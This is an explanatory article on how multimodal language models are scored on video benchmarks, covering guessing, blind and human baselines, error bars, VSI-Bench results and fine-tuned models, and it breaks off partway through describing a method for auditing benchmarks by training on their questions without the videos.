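# How multimodal language models are benchmarked on video understanding: state, retrieval and counting tasks and their baselines

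## How a video benchmark produces a score, and what the score is compared with

A multimodal model is a large language model that also takes images or video frames as input. Video benchmarks are the standard tests of how well such a model follows what happens in a video. A benchmark has a fixed set of videos, questions about them and an answer key, and a model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. Researchers use the scores to compare models and to support claims about particular abilities, for example that a model can keep track of an object while it is out of sight or count how often something happened.

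*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years. Its audit of 115 of them found that models can often use shortcuts, which lead to the right answer without the ability being tested. A raw score therefore means little on its own. On one widely used counting task, a model can score 45% by answering "3" to every question, so a score of 45% there is no evidence of counting. A score should be reported alongside the scores achieved by guessing, by a model without the video, and by people, with an estimate of how much of the result could be due to luck in the choice of questions.

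### From video to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which for text are short pieces of words. To prepare a video for the model, software first selects still frames from it. A visual encoder (a neural network trained on images or video) turns the frames into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts those into the format the language model uses for text tokens. The resulting video tokens go into the model's input alongside the question. *MVBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this design, VideoChat2, which received 16 frames of each video at test time.

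Processing tokens takes memory and costs money, so the number of frames is limited. This limit is called the frame budget, and who sets it depends on the kind of model. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download; most papers call it "open-source". A commercial model is available only through its owner's service. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 32 evenly spaced frames to each open-weight model and 16 to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but uploaded whole videos to Google's Gemini, which does its own sampling. Gemini samples one frame per second by default, according to TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer documentation. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* page lists a default of 70 tokens per frame and a maximum of about an hour for video without sound, so an hour of video at the default settings takes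 about 250,000 tokens. Android Authority reported that in September 2026 Google added a mode in which Gemini selects which parts of a video to watch and at what speed, so Gemini scores should now be reported with the mode used.

A model misses whatever happens between two sampled frames. *DataVista* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on news and explainer videos built around animated charts. The median video runs for 5.6 minutes, so sampling 50 frames leaves more than six seconds between them. In one basketball video, the table of results appeared and disappeared between two sampled frames, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered wrongly from the frames. When given the complete video with sound, it read off 18 and 14 successful shots and added them to get 32.

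Some failures have causes other than missing frames. Xie and colleagues found that going from 8 frames to 32 raised average accuracy by 11.6 points on questions about reading charts but by only 2.1 on questions about the narrative. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that stretching computer-generated videos so that each event covered more frames raised scores only marginally. The paper gives each open-weight model's best result from runs with budgets of 16, 32, 64 and 128 frames, which slightly favors those models because the highest of four noisy scores tends to be above a model's true level.

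### Asking the question and finding the answer

The input usually consists of the frames, a general instruction, the question with any options, and a request for a certain form of answer, in that order. The model replies in text, and a program finds the answer in that text and compares it with the answer key. The program that Song and colleagues used looks for an option letter at the start of the reply, then for a line such as "Answer: C", then for the wording of one of the options.

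The way a program extracts the chosen option from a model's reply can change a score more than switching to a new model does. Li and colleagues ended their prompt with "Best Option: (" so that the natural continuation was a letter. Without those words, their program could find an option in only 78.2% of replies from VideoChat, an older model, which scored 22.8%. With them, the program found an option every time and the score rose to 35.5%, although the model's ability to understand video had not changed. The lower score is below the 27.3% expected from random choice on the same questions. A score below chance is often a reason to check the format of the replies before drawing conclusions about the model.

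Questions like these are discriminative tasks, meaning that they have one checkable answer, such as an option letter or a number. The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a person or another language model judge the text. People are slow and expensive, and model judges score the same answers differently. In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B mark the same free-text answers on MSVD-QA, an older benchmark. One set of answers, written by a model that had seen no video, got 29.1% from one judge and 51.9% from the other. Li and colleagues chose multiple choice for this reason.

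Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions. A model that knows the answer to 40% of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest can expect to score 55%. The options can also reveal the answer. If three of them are implausible, a model can pick the fourth without the video. Models can also answer some free-text questions without the video, as the MSVD-QA result shows, but a list of options makes this problem worse.

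### State tracking, retrieval and counting

Three types of discriminative task recur in recent video benchmarks.

A state-tracking task is a question whose answer requires tracking something as it changes during the video. In the shell game, for example, a ball goes under one of three cups, someone shuffles the cups, and the viewer must say where the ball is. The last frame shows three identical cups, so the viewer can know the answer only by following the ball's position through each swap.

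In a retrieval task, which some papers call "recall", a model answers a question by finding the right moment or moments in a video. Someone who searches a home recording to see where they put down their keys is doing retrieval. Once they find that moment, the rest of the recording doesn't matter.

A counting task is a question about how many objects or events appeared, such as how many cars passed the window in ten minutes. The viewer has to notice every car and count each one only once.

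The task categories overlap. Counting page turns, for example, requires keeping a running total, which is a state, so Yu and colleagues treat counts as one of the things a model may have to track.

MVBench is an early general benchmark that includes state, retrieval and counting tasks among many others. Li and colleagues took clips, mostly 5 to 35 seconds long, from 11 existing video datasets and converted the datasets' annotations into multiple-choice questions, partly with ChatGPT. They made 200 questions for each of 20 tasks, with three to five options per question. The scores below are percentages from their own tests.

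| Type | MVBench task | Example | Random choice | VideoChat2, blank video | VideoChat2, 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | Object Shuffle | Where is the hidden object when the game ends? | 33.3 | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| Retrieval | Action Localization | In which part of the video does someone sit on a couch? | 25.0 | 27.0 | 23.0 |
| Counting | Action Count | How many times did the person launch objects? | 33.3 | 41.5 | 39.0 |
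| Average of all 20 tasks | | | 27.3 | 34.7 | 51.1 |

VideoChat2 led the benchmark by more than 15 points, but on the tracking, retrieval and counting tasks it did about as well with a blank video as with the real one. The comparison is a little rough because the blank-video version also lacked part of the model's training, but differences of two to four points on 200 questions are well within chance. The lead came from other tasks, such as questions about how the scene changes, where VideoChat2 scored 88.5%. An average over mixed tasks can therefore rise substantially without any improvement in tracking, retrieval or counting.

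VideoChat2 is also close to a third category, the fine-tuned model, which has had further training on examples resembling the benchmark's tasks. Li and colleagues trained it on two million samples from 34 datasets, including questions about CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated clips of colliding shapes that also supplied several MVBench tasks. They suggest that the model did poorly on position and counting because its training did not include such tasks. A high score after this sort of training may reflect general ability or familiarity with one form of question, and the score does not separate the two. The fine-tuned and open-weight categories overlap, since most fine-tuned models in the literature started as open-weight ones.

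### What guessing earns

The random baseline is the expected score from picking an option uniformly at random. For a question with k options it is 1/k, so 25% for four options. When tasks have different numbers of options, the baseline is an average. TVBench, which Cores and colleagues built to address faults they found in MVBench, has tasks with two, three or four options, and *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) gives its average chance level as 31.5%.

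The stated chance level is sometimes wrong. Song and colleagues compared the declared number of options with the number in the questions and found many mismatches. For example, VideoMathQA's declared count was five, which implies a chance level of 20%, but most of the questions they sampled had two options, and the actual chance level was 44.5%. A baseline can also be too low because some options are never correct. MVBench's Action Antonym task offers an action, its opposite and "not sure", which is never the answer. The official baseline is 33.3%, but guessing between the other two options gives 50% on average. VideoChat2 scored 49.5% with blank video.

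Questions that ask for a number without offering options have no random baseline, because there is no finite list to choose from. They do have a frequency baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common correct answer to that type of question. If only exact answers earn credit, this baseline equals the share of questions with that answer. Cores and colleagues found that "3" is correct for 90 of the 200 questions in MVBench's multiple-choice Action Count task, so the frequency baseline is 45%, almost 12 points above the random baseline. GPT-4o, tested without any video, answered "3" on 88 questions and scored 44.0%. The best video model in their comparison, Tarsier-34B, scored 46.5%.

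Exact marking is harsh on numbers. A model that counts 19 chairs where there are 20 has done better than one that says 4, and both get nothing. Mean relative accuracy (MRA) gives partial credit. Yang and colleagues introduced it, together with this pair of guessing baselines, for their benchmark VSI-Bench. It takes the relative error of the guess and compares it with ten tolerances, 50%, 45%, 40% and so on down to 5%:

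MRA = (number of tolerances t for which |guess − truth| / truth < t) / 10

The score for a set of questions is the average of the scores on each question. The inequality is strict, so a guess that is off by exactly 50% scores zero.

Suppose a benchmark has ten counting questions. The correct answer is 2 for four of them, 3 for three, 4 for two and 6 for one. A model that doesn't use the video outputs "2" for every question.

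| Correct answer | Questions | Relative error of "2" | Tolerances beaten | Marks in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 4 of 10 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 67% | 0 of 10 | 0 |

Without watching the video, the model scores 40% by exact match and 52% by mean relative accuracy (MRA). The MRA score is 12 points higher because MRA gives partial credit, so a model's MRA score should be compared with a baseline also measured in MRA.

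No other whole number does as well on these ten questions; "3" would get 40%. Under MRA, though, the most common answer is not always the best constant guess. If the marking program accepts decimals, answering 2.05 every time scores 54%, because it is close enough to 2 to pass the tightest tolerance and its error against 4 is just under the 50% limit. MRA is also stricter on small counts than it may seem. Being off by one gets 80% of the mark when the true count is 10, 40% when it is 3, and nothing when it is 2.

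In this form, the frequency baseline is calculated from the test's own answers. It always guesses 2 because 2 is the most common answer, which a model taking the test for the first time does not know. The baseline is therefore the highest score possible from giving the same answer to every question, and a model may score below it without being worse than a guesser who hasn't seen the answers. A model can still score above the baseline by guessing if it varies its guesses with the wording of the questions.

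Xie and colleagues estimated a most-common-answer baseline for DataVista without using the answers to the questions being predicted. They split the videos into five groups, keeping all the questions about one video together, and predicted the answers for each group from the most common answers in the other four. This held-out baseline scores 27.5%, compared with 20.8% for random choice. Random choice scores below 25% because some questions ask for every correct option out of four, and a random pick from the 15 possible non-empty selections is right one time in 15. On the benchmark's second level, which covers reasoning across charts and over time, the held-out baseline scores 18.3%, lower than the 19.5% for random choice. A baseline that took the most common answers from the key for those same questions could not score below random choice, because the most common of k answers is right at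 least 1/k of the time. The held-out baseline better estimates what a guesser with some experience of a test would score, but the key-based one is a more cautious standard for judging a model.

### Without the video, and with people

The blind baseline measures a less crude form of guessing than always giving the same answer. It is the score of a model given the question and options but no video. Song and colleagues told the model that it would not be shown the video and instructed it to "Guess the most likely answer from the question and options alone." The instruction matters because unanswered questions earn no marks, so the baseline would understate how well the model can do without the video.

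Blind scores can be far above the guessing baselines. Xie and colleagues first removed every question that Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly from the text alone, about three-quarters of the 28,897 candidates. On a sample of the remaining questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55.6% right without seeing any frames, twice the frequency baseline.

Text-only scores also rise over time, as language models improve. In 2024 Cores and colleagues measured 38.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on MVBench from text alone. In the 2026 sample of Song and colleagues, where chance was 28.7%, a text-only model reached 46.0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames reached 67.7%. The text-only model thus achieved nearly half of Gemini's gain over chance without seeing the video. Text-only scores are closer to chance on TVBench. In 2024 text-only models and most video models scored at chance on it, and in 2026 a text-only model scored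 40.7% where chance was 33.4%. In their November 2026 update, Cores and colleagues report 87.35% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with extended reasoning switched on. Because the text-only score is so low, little of that result can come from the text.

The human baseline, at the other end of the scale, is the score of people who answer the same questions under a stated viewing rule, and these rules vary considerably. Yang and colleagues gave people unlimited time and let them replay the video, on a subset of 400 questions. Yu and colleagues tested members of their own team on questions those people had not helped to write. For DataVista, six evaluators watched complete videos with the original sound, and two of them answered each question. They scored 91.7%, and the two answers to a question matched exactly 88.6% of the time. The models they were compared with received 50 frames without sound,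 with or without subtitles.

With a guessing baseline c, a human baseline h and a model's score s, the normalised score is

(s − c) / (h − c)

A normalised score is the share of the distance from guessing to human performance that the model has covered. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.0% on DataVista over the runs with and without subtitles. With a frequency baseline of 27.5% and human performance of 91.7%, its normalised score is (70.0 − 27.5) / (91.7 − 27.5), or 66%. The weakest model in the comparison, the small open-weight InternVL3-2B, scored 31.1%, nearly half of Gemini's raw score, but its normalised score is 6%.

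The normalised score depends heavily on the values used for c and h. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the complete video with sound, as the people had, it scored 73.5% and its normalised score rose from 66% to 72%, so part of the gap between it and people came from the difference in input. Replacing the guessing baseline with the model's own blind score of 55.6% lowers the original 66% to about 40%, though this figure is rough because the blind score comes from a sample. A normalised score can be negative, if a model does worse than guessing, and can exceed 100%.

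### How far a score could move by chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions someone might have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard treatment. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 300 questions that is 5.7 points either way at an accuracy of 50%, and 5.2 points at 30% or 70%. Two models at 52% and 56% on such a test are hard to tell apart. Song and colleagues, who sampled up to 300 questions from most benchmarks, treat differences of up to 5 points as a tie.

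The formula assumes a large number of questions, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred. Two earlier state-tracking benchmarks that Yu and colleagues list have 100 and 101 questions. For scores near 50% on these benchmarks, the formula gives an approximate margin of 10 points either way.

Video benchmarks also often ask several questions about the same video. If a model misreads the video, it may miss all of them, so seven questions about one video provide less information than seven about different videos. Miller found that accounting for such groups of questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only a tenth on another. For DataVista, Xie and colleagues randomly resampled whole videos 10,000 times and recomputed the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 71.7% with subtitles had an interval of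 70.5% to 73.1%, or about 1.3 points either way, compared with 1.1 points from the simple formula.

Two results on the same questions can be compared more precisely by taking the difference on each question, as Miller recommends. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, and taking the difference cancels this shared variation. Few video papers report enough for a reader to do this. For example, Yang and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.8% on 400 questions when the video came before the question and 46.3% when it came after. Each score alone has a margin of error of up to 5 points, so the two averages do not show whether the order made a difference.

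## VSI-Bench: counting and measuring in room videos

VSI-Bench tests what a model can work out about a room from a video of it, such as how many chairs there are, how far the sofa is from the television, or which way to turn to reach the door. Yang and colleagues published it in December 2024, with over 5,000 questions on 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Since then, the best average score among models not tuned for the benchmark has risen from 45% to above 60%, compared with 79% for people. Models now estimate object sizes better than people do, but several leading commercial models still score lower on counting than they would by always answering "2".

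### From 3D scans to questions

The videos come from three public collections of indoor scans: 150 from ARKitScenes, 88 from ScanNet and 50 from ScanNet++. Researchers use these collections to study 3D reconstruction, so each video comes with a 3D model of the room and labeled boxes around the objects in it. Yang and colleagues used these to make a record of each room, listing its area, the number of objects of each kind, and the position and dimensions of each box. They left out kinds of object that are rare or very small, to make the questions depend less on visual perception.

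For seven of the eight tasks, a program then filled in question templates and took the answers from the records. An object's size, for example, is the longest side of its box, and the distance between two objects is the shortest distance between points in their boxes. The program dropped questions whose possible answers were too close, such as which object is nearest to the door when two candidates' distances differ by less than 15 centimeters. People wrote the routes for the eighth task, route planning. Each route has about two to five movements, and the question leaves out the turns for the model to fill in.

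| Task | What the question asks for | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | How many objects of one kind are in the room | Number |
| Absolute distance | Meters between the closest points of two objects | Number |
| Object size | An object's longest dimension, in centimeters | Number |
| Room size | Floor area in square meters | Number |
| Relative distance | Which of four objects is closest to a fifth | Multiple choice |
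| Relative direction | Where an object is for someone standing by a second object and facing a third | Multiple choice |
| Route plan | Which turns complete a route between two objects | Multiple choice |
| Appearance order | The order in which four kinds of object first come into view | Multiple choice |

Object count is a counting task, and appearance order is a retrieval task that requires finding four moments instead of one. The other six tasks cover the layout and dimensions of a room that stays the same while the camera moves, so the model has to remember the room but not track a changing state.

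People checked VSI-Bench in two stages. They first removed scans with large gaps and verified the records, especially the object counts. Then they answered the questions without seeing the answer key and flagged answers they thought were wrong. The team traced each flag to its source and corrected the record, template or rule, which could fix many questions at once.

Many errors remained after this process. *ReVSI* (2026), which audited and rebuilt the benchmark, found objects missing from the records, doors and windows with physically impossible heights, and room areas distorted by gaps in the scans. A model or a person can therefore lose marks for a correct estimate.

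### The results of December 2024

Yang and colleagues tested 3 commercial models and 12 open-weight ones. The table shows their results for the best model of each type, using accuracy for multiple-choice questions and mean relative accuracy for numerical ones. The average gives each task equal weight. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reprints the frequency baseline under the name "Random Choice".

| Task | Random baseline | Frequency baseline | Gemini 1.5 Pro, no video | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-Video-72B | People |
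|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | – | 62.1 | 30.6 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 94.3 |
| Absolute distance | – | 32.0 | 11.5 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 47.0 |
| Object size | – | 29.9 | 51.5 | 64.1 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Room size | – | 33.1 | 33.1 | 43.6 | 35.3 | 45.9 |
| Relative distance | 25.0 | 25.1 | 33.8 | 51.3 | 42.4 | 94.7 |
| Relative direction | 36.1 | 47.9 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 36.7 | 95.8 |
| Route plan | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 95.8 |
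| Appearance order | 25.0 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 34.6 | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| Average | – | 34.0 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 40.9 | 79.2 |

The two best open-weight models, LLaVA-Video-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B, came within 4 to 5 points of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Seven of the twelve open-weight models fell below the frequency baseline's reported average of 34.0%, and GPT-4o equaled it. However, the baseline's eight task scores in the table average 35.5%. GPT-4o and an eighth open-weight model, InternVL2-8B, at 34.6%, also fall below that figure.

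People scored 94% to 100% on counting, layout and order, but 46% to 60% on the three measurement tasks. Lengths are hard to judge by eye, and the metric is strict. Someone who estimates that a 200-centimeter sofa is 150 centimeters long gets half credit. Errors in the answer key may also account for some of the lost points.

People answered only the 400-question subset, with 50 questions per task, so the fair comparison is with Gemini's score on the same questions, 48.8%. That makes the gap 30 points instead of 34. Yang and colleagues consider the subset representative because the models rank in much the same order on it as on the full benchmark. However, the subset's appearance-order questions look easier than the full set's. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 68.0% of them right, compared with 34.6% on the full set, a difference far too large for chance on 50 questions. LLaVA-Video-72B also scored 7 points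 higher on the subset for this task.

### What models could answer without the video

Yang and colleagues asked the models the same questions without the video. Averaged over six of the strongest models, the video helped most with object count, room size, relative distance and appearance order. On absolute distance, relative direction and route planning, the models struggled to beat the frequency baseline with or without the video. On relative direction, for instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 44.6% without the video and 46.3% with it, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 47.9%.

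Gemini gained almost 26 points on counting from the video but still scored 6 points below the 62.1% baseline, which none of the 15 models reached. The baseline is this high because Yang and colleagues left out objects that occur only once in a room, to avoid trivial questions. This made 2 the smallest possible answer and also the most common one. According to *ReVSI*, 2 is correct for 53% of the counting questions, and partial credit for near misses raises the score for always answering "2" to 62%. LongVILA-8B, which often answered 2 when it had no video, scored 47% without the video and only 29% with it.

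Some of the gains are also inflated, because certain models gave few usable answers without the video. GPT-4o's blind scores were 0.1% on counting, 0.0% on room size and 10.8% on relative distance, where random guessing scores 25%. Scores that low suggest refusals or zeros, so the rise in its average from 14.5% without the video to 34.0% with it overstates how much the frames helped. In another test, GPT-4o received captions of the frames written by LLaVA-Video-72B and scored 29.3%.

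Object size is the task where blind models did far better than the frequency baseline, with Gemini scoring 51.5% against the baseline's 29.9%. The question names the object, and most objects of the same kind are similar in size. A model that has learned from text that beds are about two meters long can give a good estimate for a bed it has never seen. The frequency baseline scores lower because it gives the same number for a bed and a stool.

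*ReVSI* tested newer models for the same habit by replacing every frame with a black image and telling the model to answer from visual evidence. On object size, InternVL3.5-8B scored 65.0% with the real videos and 50.3% with the black frames. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.3% with the real videos and 0.7% with the black frames. The two models' scores on real videos are nearly the same, even though InternVL answered from common knowledge when the frames were black. Qwen's near-zero score doesn't prove that it measures objects in real videos, since it may recognize a bed and give a typical size.

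### Why Gemini 1.5 Pro got questions wrong

To find the main cause of failure, Yang and colleagues reviewed 163 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on the 400-question subset. These were all its wrong multiple-choice answers and the worse half of its numerical ones. After each answer they asked the model to explain it step by step, and people then sorted the errors into four groups:

- failing to recognize an object, or mistaking it for another
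- slips in logic, arithmetic or reading the question
- misjudging a distance, direction or size
- failing to convert the camera's view into a layout of the room

The last two groups, which the paper calls spatial reasoning, made up about 71% of the errors. In one route question, the camera panned right from the bed to the window, and the model answered that the robot should turn right, although someone coming from the door would have to turn left.

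The 71% is weak evidence about what goes on inside the model. Gemini wrote each explanation after giving its answer, so a plausible explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. If the model failed to detect the sofa, it could still describe a coherent but wrong layout, and a reviewer would then classify the mistake as a reasoning error. The definitions also raise the figure because they count misjudging a distance, a direction or a size as a reasoning error, and most VSI-Bench questions ask for one of these.

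A second experiment gives better evidence because it changes the information the model has. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini to place the objects on a 10-by-10 grid and use this map to answer the relative distance questions. Accuracy rose from 46% to 56%. With a correct map it reached 66%, and with a correct map on a 20-by-20 grid it reached 78%. Wrong object positions were thus a large part of the problem, though even with correct positions Gemini got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Gemini's own map was accurate only locally. It put neighboring objects the right distance apart, to within one square, 64% of the time, but almost never did so for objects at opposite ends of the room. The accuracy figures are rough because the 46% is Gemini's score on the subset's 50 questions, so the first ten-point gain would be five questions. For the smaller LLaVA-Video-7B, drawing a map first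 lowered accuracy from 40% to 32%.

### Scores since 2025

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reran the benchmark on the models available after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. *Spatial-TTT* added models from the following months, and *Space-X* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest ones. The table includes only general-purpose models not trained specially for VSI-Bench; the next section covers models that were.

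| Published | Model | Average | Object count | Object size | Relative direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 46.0 | 68.7 | 43.9 |
| 2025 | InternVL3-78B (open-weight) | 47.6 | 71.0 | 53.2 | 38.4 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.0 | 49.0 | 71.5 | 57.5 |
| March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 69.3 | 41.3 |
| March 2026 | Seed 2.0 | 50.7 | 49.4 | 69.5 | 44.9 |
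| March 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B (open-weight) | 57.9 | 67.5 | 76.3 | 50.9 |
| November 2026, ten frames | Gemini 4 Argon | 63.3 | – | – | – |
| November 2026, ten frames | GPT-6 Astra | 61.1 | – | – | – |
| November 2026, ten frames | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.1 | – | – | – |
| November 2026, ten frames | GPT-6 Sol | 48.4 | – | – | – |

GPT-5 covers 46% of the gap between the published frequency baseline (34.0%) and the human score (79.2%), up from 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It beat people by 13 points on object size and slightly on room size, but trailed them by 47 points on relative direction, where it was less than a point above the frequency baseline. Gemini 3 Pro was the first Google model in these tests to clearly beat that baseline on relative direction. It also scored 61.9% on route planning, up from 36.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

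The small Qwen3-VL-8B has a higher average score on VSI-Bench than both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its 18.5-point lead over Gemini on counting raises its average by 2.3 points relative to Gemini's, which is more than the total gap between their averages. Qwen's higher rank therefore depends on the counting task, so it matters whether that score measures the ability to count.

*ReVSI* checked this by removing every frame that showed the object being counted, so that the correct answer was zero. People answered "0" every time, compared with 74.0% of the time for GPT-5.2, 62.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3.5-38B did so 9.1% of the time, although it scores 73.9% on VSI-Bench's own counting questions. When every frame was black, Qwen almost always answered "0", while InternVL3.5-38B kept answering "2". The open-weight models apparently relied, to different degrees, on what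 rooms usually contain.

On *ReVSI*'s own counting questions, the order reverses, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 60.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B 40.4%. The paper concludes that VSI-Bench underrates commercial models, but the breakdown by question type complicates this. When a question asks about one kind of object, as in VSI-Bench, Qwen still leads by 62.9% to 58.3%. On a type that *ReVSI* added, which asks for the total of two kinds of object, Qwen scores 18.0% and Gemini 61.9%. Correcting the labels did help Gemini, which scored 45.3% on VSI-Bench's version. But most of the reversal comes from the added questions, on which a model can no longer score well by habitually answering "2".

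The November 2026 scores probably underestimate the newest models, since each model started from only ten frames. Zhang and colleagues also ran the models inside an agent, a program that supplies measuring tools and a memory for what the model has already seen. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 61.1% to 72.0%, though the higher score reflects some tuning, because a second agent had revised the program using scored attempts. A training-free method in *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) gained less, raising the average score from 59.8% to 61.4% with 64 frames.

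### How frames, prompts and metrics move the score

Yang and colleagues found that the number of frames made little difference to the models of 2024. It does affect which questions have an answer at all. *ReVSI* counted how many VSI-Bench questions still have the right answer when a model sees only evenly spaced frames:

| Task | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 77% | 88% | 94% |
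| Relative distance | 54% | 80% | 92% |
| Appearance order | 28% | 48% | 70% |

In the original test, GPT-4o received 16 frames and scored 28.5% on appearance order, so the frames did not contain enough information to answer most of those questions.

The wording of the prompt can even change which of two models scores higher. VSI-Bench's official prompt asks for a direct answer. Cai and colleagues also tried a standardized prompt that asks the model to reason step by step and put its answer between tags, which lowered GPT-5's score from 55.0% to 52.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the official prompt, 37.4% to 26.5%, but lost to it with the standardized one, 29.6% to 33.0%. In 2024, asking for step-by-step reasoning had already lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by about 4 points, with the largest losses on object and room size. *ReVSI* points out that the official prompt asks open-weight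 models for "a single word or phrase", even though the marking program can't reliably read "three" as 3.

Cai and colleagues' standardized metric changes the score more than their prompt does. For multiple-choice questions, it replaces accuracy with chance-adjusted accuracy, which is rescaled so that the random baseline scores 0% and a perfect result, rather than the human baseline, scores 100%. With the same prompt, GPT-5's average falls from 52.8% to 43.8%, and its score on the multiple-choice questions alone is 36.3%. On relative direction it scores 14%, which corresponds to about 43% of answers correct. The human average falls only from 79.2% to 78.5%, because the adjustment barely lowers scores near 100%.

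Mean relative accuracy is stricter on short distances, as it is on small counts, and many distances in VSI-Bench are under 2 meters. *ReVSI* removed those under 1 meter and added longer ones. Most models scored higher, although the paper describes long distances as the harder test of spatial understanding.

Because so many choices are open, papers report different scores for the same model. For Gemini 3 Pro, *Spatial-TTT* gives 56.0%, *ReVSI* gives 60.5% on the 400-question subset, and *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) quotes 52.5% for the preview version. A chat version of GPT-5 scored 49.1% in *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026), 6 points below the version that Cai and colleagues tested. A lead of a few points on VSI-Bench is therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same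 test, with the same frames, prompt and metric.

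## Fine-tuned models on VSI-Bench, and what can be learned from its questions alone

The highest scores on VSI-Bench belong to small models fine-tuned on questions about rooms. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3% for one with 10 billion. The best general-purpose model in the November 2026 tests, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 63.3% from ten frames.

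A fine-tuned model that scores higher on VSI-Bench may have learned to work out distances and layouts from video, or it may have learned the usual answers to this kind of question. Experiments that hide the video suggest that both happen, and that a model can get a large part of the improvement from the questions alone.

### Half a million questions about rooms

Cambrian-S is a family of open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, released in November 2025. In *Cambrian-S*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models did badly on spatial questions simply because their training data contained too little spatial material. They built VSI-590K, a training set of 590,667 question-answer pairs about 5,963 videos and 44,858 still images.

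VSI-590K closely resembles VSI-Bench. 49% of its questions come from ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes, the three collections of indoor scans that also supplied the benchmark. The rooms are different, because VSI-590K uses the collections' training portions and VSI-Bench uses the portions held back for testing. A program wrote the questions from templates such as "How many {object} are present?", as it did for most of the benchmark. Yang, Huang and colleagues added variety by using several wordings per question, feet as well as meters, simulated homes, and frames from YouTube room tours whose geometry they estimated automatically. The training set covers seven of the benchmark's eight tasks. They left out route planning because people would have had to write the questions.

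The 7-billion-weight model, which had already learned from images and 3 million general video examples, scored 35.7% on VSI-Bench before this training and 67.5% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the same comparison, scored 51.5%. The smallest Cambrian-S model, with half a billion weights, scored 50.6%.

In a side experiment, Yang, Huang and colleagues trained a weaker starting model on one source at a time. Training on 5,187 questions from S3DIS, a collection VSI-Bench does not use, raised its counting score from 18.1% to 63.8%, but its absolute-distance score only from 20.0% to 21.0%. Always answering "2" would score nearly as high on the counting task, so the model could have made almost all of its 46-point gain by learning what a typical count is.

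Scores changed little on benchmarks that the training did not target. The final stage mixed VSI-590K with an equal number of general video examples, and scores on eight other video benchmarks changed by between −2.4 and +2.7 points, with a slight fall on average. The mixing mattered, because in an earlier trial, training on VSI-590K alone gave a higher VSI-Bench score (69.2%, compared with 65.1% for the mixture) but cut the score on Video-MME, a general test, from 62.6% to 54.1%, and on EgoSchema, which uses first-person videos, from 77.0% to 55.2%. The flat scores on general tests show that the mixture did no great harm, but they are little evidence of whether the model learned spatial skills, because few of those tests' questions need them.

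Route planning is more informative because Cambrian-S-7B was not trained on questions of that type. It is the only VSI-Bench task on which Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Cambrian-S-7B, by 45.9% to 41.8%. Cambrian-S-7B leads on the other seven by 9 to 29 points. Yang, Huang and colleagues count the 41.8% as a sign of generalization because it exceeds Gemini 1.5 Pro's 36.0%, but the task has only 194 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

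The experiments with the weaker model offer a better sign. Training on VSI-590K raised its route-planning score from 24.6% to 36.6%, but the score was 27.3% when the team left out the questions that compare objects' positions, sizes or numbers. The model apparently learned something from those questions that carried over to route planning, although 36.6% is a modest gain over the task's frequency baseline of 28.4%.

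### Training a model on the test without the videos

In the same month, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, proposed a way to measure how much of a benchmark a model could answer from patterns in the text. All five authors had also worked on Cambrian-S, and two had led the work on VSI-Bench. They advise benchmark designers to try to cheat on their own benchmarks before others do.

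The test works as follows:

1. Take the benchmark's questions, options and correct answers, and discard the videos.
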